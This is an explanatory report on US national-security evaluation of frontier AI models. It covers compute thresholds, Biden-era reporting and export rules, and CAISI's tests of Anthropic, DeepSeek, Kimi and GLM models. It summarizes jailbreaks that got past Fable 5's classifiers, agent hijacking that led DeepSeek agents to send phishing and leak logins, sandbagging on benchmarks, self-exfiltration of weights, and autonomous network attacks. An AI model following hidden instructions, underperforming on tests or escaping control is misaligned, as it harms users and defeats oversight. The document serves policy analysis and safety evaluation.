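# How the US Government Evaluates Frontier AI Models for National-Security Risk: What Has and Has Not Been Established

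## What a national-security evaluation of an AI model measures and decides

The United States government tests advanced AI models for dangers to national security and has restricted some of them. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic, which took both offline for two weeks or more. Developers cannot look up the point at which a model becomes a security risk. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump also signed in June, called for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August and kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a nonprofit sued for the documents and the administration still declined to produce the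 key ones.

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In a national-security evaluation, someone measures what such a model can do and how easily a malicious user could get it to do so. An official then decides separately whether the result justifies a restriction. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office whose initials became CAISSI in autumn 2026, does part of the federal measuring. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

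### The dangers under test

Cyberattack is the easiest danger to test because evaluators can check the results directly. They can give a model software with known flaws, see whether it finds them, and then ask it to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. Running the exploit shows whether it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the classified US benchmark as covering only cyber capabilities.

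The risk from biological and chemical weapons is harder to evaluate. A model mostly contributes advice, such as which method to use, why a batch failed, or what to try next. Responsible testers can't let anyone finish a weapon, so they use written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Causing a catastrophe would take more than doing well on these tests, and nobody knows exactly how much more.

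Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people running it, for example by entering computer systems without permission. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) treats a model's exfiltration of its own parameters, the numbers that make up the model, as a serious incident that the developer must report. In December 2026, six US companies agreed to announce controls to keep their models from entering systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A filter that blocks users' bad requests does little to prevent loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user.

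### Capability, added help and remaining risk

A capability is something a model can do. Evaluators usually measure it with the model's safeguards reduced or removed, to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. The added help, which specialists call uplift, is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other AI models alone. The residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards and limits on access are in place.

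Models with the same underlying capability can pose different residual risks, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 show. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to everyone with heavy filtering. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. On that evidence, the bypass worked but gave users almost no help beyond what weaker models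 could already provide.

The evidence comes from the company whose product was at stake, and it covers only the findings in Amazon's report. The same trick might have produced something more dangerous from Fable 5 on a different target.

Added help is also a flawed measure, whoever does the measuring, because the baseline changes as other models are released. Once several comparable models are on the market, each new one adds little to what an attacker already has, even though the total help available keeps growing. A government that looked only at what each new model adds could approve every one of them while the total help to attackers grew substantially.

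### Training compute as a criterion

A government can judge which AI models are risky by the computing power used to train them, their measured capabilities, the strength of their safeguards, or the developer's identity and conduct.

Training compute is the easiest of these to put a number on. It is the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For most language models a short formula comes close:

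C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains the factor of six. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

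Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because Meta published both numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues report that a fuller calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore at almost four times the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk, but well below the 10^26 general reporting threshold that the Biden administration used.

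A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually achieve. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of peak, in the middle of the usual range, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible for a run of this kind. Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can disagree by up to a factor of two. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, the usual practice is to count only the active ones, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does in its table of open models.

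Outsiders often have none of the inputs needed to calculate a model's training compute. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified 33 models that it estimated at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. For many of them it had to estimate compute from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Only two of the 33, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26. By these estimates, a government threshold of 10^26 would cover far fewer models than one of 10^25.

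The serious objection to compute thresholds is that they measure the computing used to train a model, not the capabilities governments care about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists reasons the two diverge. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can produce comparable abilities with little compute, and the European Commission lets developers leave the stronger model's training out of the count. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, typically needs less than 1 percent of the original compute. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each answer, which raises performance without adding training compute. None of the threshold rules surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) imposes a duty on developers for doing this.

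Erben and colleagues concede much of this but still defend the measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, outsiders can check it against chip and cloud records without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks spending, so it picks out the best-resourced companies. They would use it only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny. That modest role is probably the right one, because a compute figure can help an agency choose which models to examine but can't show whether a model would help someone break into a power grid.

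### Capability, safeguards and the developer as criteria

Thresholds based on measured capability address the danger directly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies requiring stronger security and deployment controls for a model that reaches a stated capability. However, nobody can test a model before it exists. Capability thresholds also don't account for who gets the model, a criticism the *MAIAM* paper makes of both developers' policies and compute rules. Access matters because a model that can write exploits poses a different risk when only a few vetted defenders can use it than when anyone can sign up.

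A criterion based on safeguards comes closer to the risk the public faces. Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) might unlock only harmless material. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behavior, and the most serious kind, a universal jailbreak, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic and its partners have proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how little effort they take to use, and how easily someone could find them. Anthropic says governments still have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

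This criterion does not account for how quickly someone can remove a model's safeguards. Meta released the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, and a user who has a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing requests. Someone who stole a closed model's parameters could do the same. A strong score on safeguards therefore means most when the developer also keeps the model secure.

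The last kind of criterion concerns the company that developed the model, including who owns it and whether it protects its systems, reports incidents and keeps its promises. These are fair questions because they bear on what happens after release, which no test can observe. But the answers don't measure what the model can do, and two companies with identical models could receive opposite treatment. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk belongs in this category. Such criteria also leave room for motives that have little to do with danger. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warned that the secrecy of the new US process "opens the door" to intervention against companies.

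### How evaluators produce evidence

Most evidence starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They are easy to repeat and let evaluators compare models, but they are narrow. Erben and colleagues point out that scores shift with the wording of the prompt, and that developers can train on benchmark-like tasks or make a model underperform on purpose (sandbagging). The version evaluators test may also differ from the one the public gets.

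In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model, changing tactics as they learn and often connecting it to tools that a real attacker would use. They find things that no fixed test would, but the results depend heavily on who they are and how long they have, so red-team reports are hard to compare.

Human trials come closest to measuring how much help a model adds. Researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as the internet, give both groups the same task, and compare their performance. The trials are slow and expensive, and a newer model may be available before the results are in. Findings about beginners also may not hold for trained biologists.

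With all of these methods, a model's success at a dangerous task shows that it can do the task, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to do so with the prompts, tools and time they had. Erben and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, noting that a model may have an ability and still fail because nobody drew it out properly.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed for a persistent attacker. If a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, the result rules out only success rates above about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. At a 3 percent success rate, an attacker who makes 200 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. This is a real worry in hacking, where another attempt may cost a few dollars, but it matters less for a laboratory procedure in which each attempt takes weeks.

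A model's success on a test can also be misleading. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the task may be much easier than the real attack it represents. The Fable 5 episode illustrates another problem, which is that success on a task is little evidence of added help if every weaker model can do it too. In tests of safeguards, one working jailbreak proves that a hole exists, but testers who find none in a month may have missed one.

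Who reports the result also matters. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but the public learned the government's opinion from the company whose safeguards were tested.

### Five questions for any case

Any government decision about a model answers five questions, whether or not an official writes the answers down.

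1. Authority: who decides, and under what law? An export-control statute, an executive order and a procurement rule give officials very different powers. Under Executive Order 14409 the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes for lacking any outside check.
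2. Criterion: what makes this model, or this company, a risk? The answer may be compute, capability, safeguards, the developer, or some mixture that nobody has spelled out.
3. Evidence: what must someone show, and how convincingly? One successful jailbreak is a much lower bar than a controlled trial, and a rule that demands proof of safety asks for something that testing can rarely supply.
4. Process: does the developer get notice, reasons, a chance to answer and a route of appeal? Hickok presumes that companies taking part in the classified US benchmarking will learn how their own models scored, while the public will not.
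5. Consequence: what follows from the decision? It can be as mild as a request for early access. At the other end, the European Commission has the power to order a model's recall from the market and to fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

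## Computing-power thresholds under the Biden administration, 2023–2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required US developers to report to the federal government on planned models above a published threshold of training compute. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In its final week, the Biden administration also used training compute to decide which models' parameters needed an export license. It never published a level of danger at which it would try to stop a model.

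### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply the national defense. Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. Until Commerce set technical conditions of its own, the duty applied to:

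- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second

A cluster large enough to require reporting would have needed roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would have performed 10^26 operations in 29 days.

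A company above the model limit had to describe what it was training or planned to train, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they secured them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology was supposed to write guidance. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report test results only if it had already tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, discover and exploit software flaws, use software to influence events, or replicate itself.

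Biden used a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to reach foreign developers who rent American computers. He directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could assist malicious hacking. Because nobody had settled how to identify such a model, the order provisionally presumed that a model had this potential if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster of reportable size.

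### The reporting rule that BIS proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. On January 26, 2024, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. BIS then proposed a permanent system, detailed in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

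Every quarter, a company would have notified BIS of any current training run above 10^26 operations or large cluster, and of any it planned for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions on the subjects listed in the order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing, and seven days to clarify anything BIS found unclear. Once it had nothing left to report, it would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential, so the public would not have seen them.

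In measuring the computing used for training, BIS counted multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations. Most of the arithmetic in training takes this form, so counting it as one operation would have roughly halved every total. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company couldn't leave out the computing it used after the initial run. For clusters, BIS raised the networking-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It left the biological models to a separate survey.

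BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's limits in September 2024. It described the order's minimum computing threshold as higher than "all or virtually all models in use", so the proposal would have applied mainly to models that did not exist yet.

BIS took comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024. In mid-November the policy database AGORA still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later Trump revoked the order behind the proposed rule, which never took effect. The Congressional Research Service identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148.

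### The 2024 memorandum and its division of testing

Under the order, the government learned about dangerous capabilities from the companies' own tests. In National Security Memorandum 25, signed on October 24, 2024, Biden told federal agencies to develop their own. Developers would submit models voluntarily, and the memorandum set no compute threshold for choosing which ones. The White House (2024) divided the work as follows, referring to CAISI by its original name, the AI Safety Institute.

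| Danger | Responsible agency | Task and deadline | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomous behavior | CAISI | Test at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days | No |
| Offensive cyber operations | National Security Agency | Build the capability for rapid testing, within 120 days | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration | Build the capability within 120 days; finish first evaluations of a frontier model within 180 | Both kinds |
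| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Write a plan for future tests within 210 days; Energy to start a pilot project within 270 | Yes |

The nuclear testers had the most exact instructions. They had to finish testing a model within 30 days of receiving it, and to test it both as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might improve its performance. Testing a modified version gives some idea of what someone who stole the weights could do with them. The biological and chemical work was much less advanced. Among other things, the agencies had to work out how to run such tests without other countries mistaking them for a weapons program.

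Agencies had to share their results with CAISI within 30 days. If an agency decided that someone could use a model to harm public safety "significantly", CAISI would pass the finding to the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The memorandum did not define "significantly" and gave CAISI no power to delay a release.

All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office, the earliest in February 2025. The memorandum remained in force more than sixteen months longer than the executive order. Trump rescinded and replaced it, along with its associated guidance, on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

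The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies the change by saying the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Neither complaint is about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly and making sure it is reliable there. It also asks the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence for standardized test methods within 120 days. Its published text does not assign anyone to test whether models can help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, though a classified annex that Trump also ordered may do so.

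### The export license for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its last Biden-era AI rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), five days before the change of president. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it is usually called, dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips. But it also created a new entry on the list of controlled exports, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). BIS again set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

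The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send the weights to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. In other foreign countries, only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies could store the weights, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff vetting and supply chains.

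These restrictions did not apply to open-weight models. A practical reason is that a license can do little to control a file anyone may download. As a result, one model could be restricted while another with the same training compute and abilities was not. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had already considered whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions, but recommended keeping the option for future models.

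The control had another large gap. Most foreign customers never receive a frontier model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that they send requests over the internet to servers in the United States and get answers back. A license requirement for shipping weights protects against theft and careless storage abroad, but it doesn't stop a hostile user with an ordinary account.

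Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule legally remained in effect, although many accounts treat the announcement as its end. In GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Congress's auditors concluded that Commerce had only begun to rescind it. They also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the original rule, because the government has five years to bring an export case.

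BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 19, 2026, when it also removed ECCN 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS wrote at the time that the rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For 22 months, the United States therefore had a published, compute-based license requirement for model weights that it did not enforce. The requirement was still in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

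### The missing definition of unacceptable danger

The Biden administration's order, as published in the Federal Register, defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works in many settings, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with added safeguards still met the definition.

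That list of dangers is reasonable, but nobody could have used it to decide whether a particular model met the definition. The order did not specify how far the barrier to a weapon had to fall to count as "substantially" lower, and it named no test or score. BIS copied the definition into its proposed rule but made the quarterly notice depend on compute alone. The government therefore did not have to decide whether a model was dangerous, or argue the point with the company that made it.

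Crossing 10^26 operations therefore had modest consequences. A developer that did so in 2024 had to answer the government's questions, but the reporting section did not let Commerce stop the model's release, even if the answers were alarming. Under the Diffusion Rule, a developer would have needed permission to move the weights abroad, but not to offer the model to the American public.

### Compute as a screen

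The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company knows the figure before training starts, and BIS's six-month notice relied on this. Once everyone agrees how to count operations, the total is also much harder to dispute than the meaning of "substantially".

Critics objected to the proposed rule while BIS was still taking comments. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the rule's reliance on computing thresholds. One problem with a fixed threshold is that models need less compute to reach the same ability as training methods improve. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 2.5 × 10^25 three years later, and the developer of this equally capable model would not have to report it.

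Biden told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but whether they should rise or fall depends on their purpose. A threshold meant to catch a particular danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to watch the few companies at the frontier should rise as they spend more. BIS seems to have had the frontier in mind, since it expected updates to hold down the number of companies affected. Epoch AI estimates that only two models had exceeded 10^26 operations by about mid-2025. Whether the threshold was sensibly narrow or left a serious gap depends on how dangerous the models just below it were.

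Computing used after training causes a different problem. At about two operations per parameter for each token, Llama 3.1 405B would use 8.1 × 10^17 operations on a million tokens of reasoning, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. A user could let the model work a hundred times longer on a hard problem, and perhaps solve it, with almost no change to the total. Adding this computing to the training count would therefore not help. Regulators would have to test the model with as much computing as a determined attacker could afford.

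Small or specialized models can also be dangerous. The order accounted for this in biology by setting the limit for biology models a thousand times lower, but it set no lower limit for models specialized in hacking or chemistry. A government watching only the largest training runs would not have thought to examine the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the Fable 5 episode.

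How much these faults matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers only reporting, a false alarm means some extra paperwork for a company. BIS estimated the yearly burden at 5,000 hours for all new respondents together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15, which is a small burden for companies that can afford such training runs. Using the same threshold to require an export license was more doubtful, because the license restricted where a company could keep its own product, and once there are weights to export, someone can test what the model does.

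## Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI center

Most of what the public knows about federal AI testing comes from CAISI. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, and it cannot require them to do so or stop a release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a few, mostly of Chinese models. It had not published a score at which it would consider a model too dangerous to release.

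### Origin and legal footing

The Commerce Department created the office as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, shortly after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards and doesn't regulate companies. The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. Her job was to produce guidelines, evaluate models and pursue basic research, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO*.

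Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the change as a turn from curbing risks toward competitiveness and foreign threats. Much of the work stayed the same. Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers, help write voluntary standards, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security, and look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in foreign systems. Trump's AI Action Plan added an instruction to publish evaluations of the leading Chinese models.

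No law establishes CAISI, so officials can change its name, tasks and leadership without asking Congress, and they have changed all three. Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the office formal testing duties, but Trump rescinded it in June 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that July that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on what CAISI's staff find.

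### The testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first joint evaluation by the two governments, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

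NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI test models before and after public release and do research with developers. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also permit testing in classified environments. One obvious reason is nuclear weapons, since a realistic test question could itself contain secrets.

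CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which gives the small office access to weapons specialists it could not employ itself. The Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The agencies develop tests and jointly assess risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattack, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

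NIST announced no minimum testing period and no procedure for cases where testers find something alarming. CAISI can report such a finding to the developer and other agencies. The developer may then fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway.

White House officials told CAISI to take down the announcement while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing seems to have continued, according to two people familiar with CAISI's work who spoke to Transformer.

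### DeepSeek and the danger of relying on a foreign model

CAISI has no publicly announced testing agreement with a Chinese developer, but it can still test Chinese models because their developers often publish the weights. Its first large evaluation of this kind appeared on September 30, 2025, and covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

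NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. A cheaper American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, performed about as well as DeepSeek and cost 35 percent less on average.

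CAISI tested security separately. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in CAISI's simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

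Lutnick concluded from the report that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking result supports part of this, since a company or government office that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email takes a real risk. That risk is to the people who use the model. The report was mildly reassuring about the separate risk that someone will use the model to attack the United States, because DeepSeek's models were worse at hacking than the American ones. The models' prices have no obvious bearing on either risk.

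The jailbreak figure is also less alarming than it looks, because anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. Even a score of 8 percent would not have stopped a determined attacker from misusing R1-0528. The figure matters more to a business that wants to offer the model to customers.

In its next evaluation, in November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It found the model the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi and V3.1 both scored 40 percent, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. On CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5 percent, V3.1 36.7 percent and GPT-5 65.6 percent. CAISI also found that the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI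 drew no conclusion about danger to the United States.

### Measuring how far behind a model is

By the time CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, it had a single measure for comparing models across different benchmarks. It borrowed the method from school testing, where statisticians estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. The probability that model i solves task j is:

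p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimated from the trend over many models that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

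DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI traced the difference to the choice of benchmarks, and some of CAISI's scores show how much that choice affects the estimated gap.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
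| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, non-public | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

V4 Pro almost matched Opus 4.6 on the well-known science questions but fell 16 points behind on the software test that no developer had seen. One likely explanation is that DeepSeek had tuned the model toward familiar benchmarks, though V4 Pro may also be weaker at long tasks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones where DeepSeek did badly.

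This evaluation also reversed the earlier finding on price. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

An eight-month lag is useful to know for trade policy, but it is little help in judging danger. The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 1,000 points to every model and every task would change none of the predictions. No score means "can break into a hospital" unless somebody first connects it to a real attack. If a frontier model becomes dangerous and the lag stays at eight months, an open-weight model of similar ability will be available to everybody eight months later.

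### Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two reports from July 2026 describe tests that more closely resemble real attacks. The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

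CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit in steps, from crashing the program up to running the attacker's own code. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2. CAISI had the American companies' outer safeguards switched off for this test, but left in place any refusals trained into the models.

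In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking questions, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows how willing the model was to help but not how useful its answers were.

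None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it was hijacked sooner than the closed American models when an automated system kept generating new attacks. Chinese models therefore do not all share the vulnerability to hijacking that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models in 2025.

The second report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with the UK AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It did not manage to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The same report puts GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, slightly above the figure in CAISI's separate report, which suggests that the benchmark's setup can change scores by a few points.

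The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes concluded from that one success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They also noted that the simulated network had no defenders, that setting off alarms carried no penalty, and that the designers had made sure an attack path existed. This is the most careful security conclusion that any of CAISI's published evaluations draws from a test score, because it describes an attack, a target and the help the attacker would need.

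With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If it is 10 percent, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has about a 65 percent chance of getting into at least one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of the attempts.

### What followed for the Chinese models

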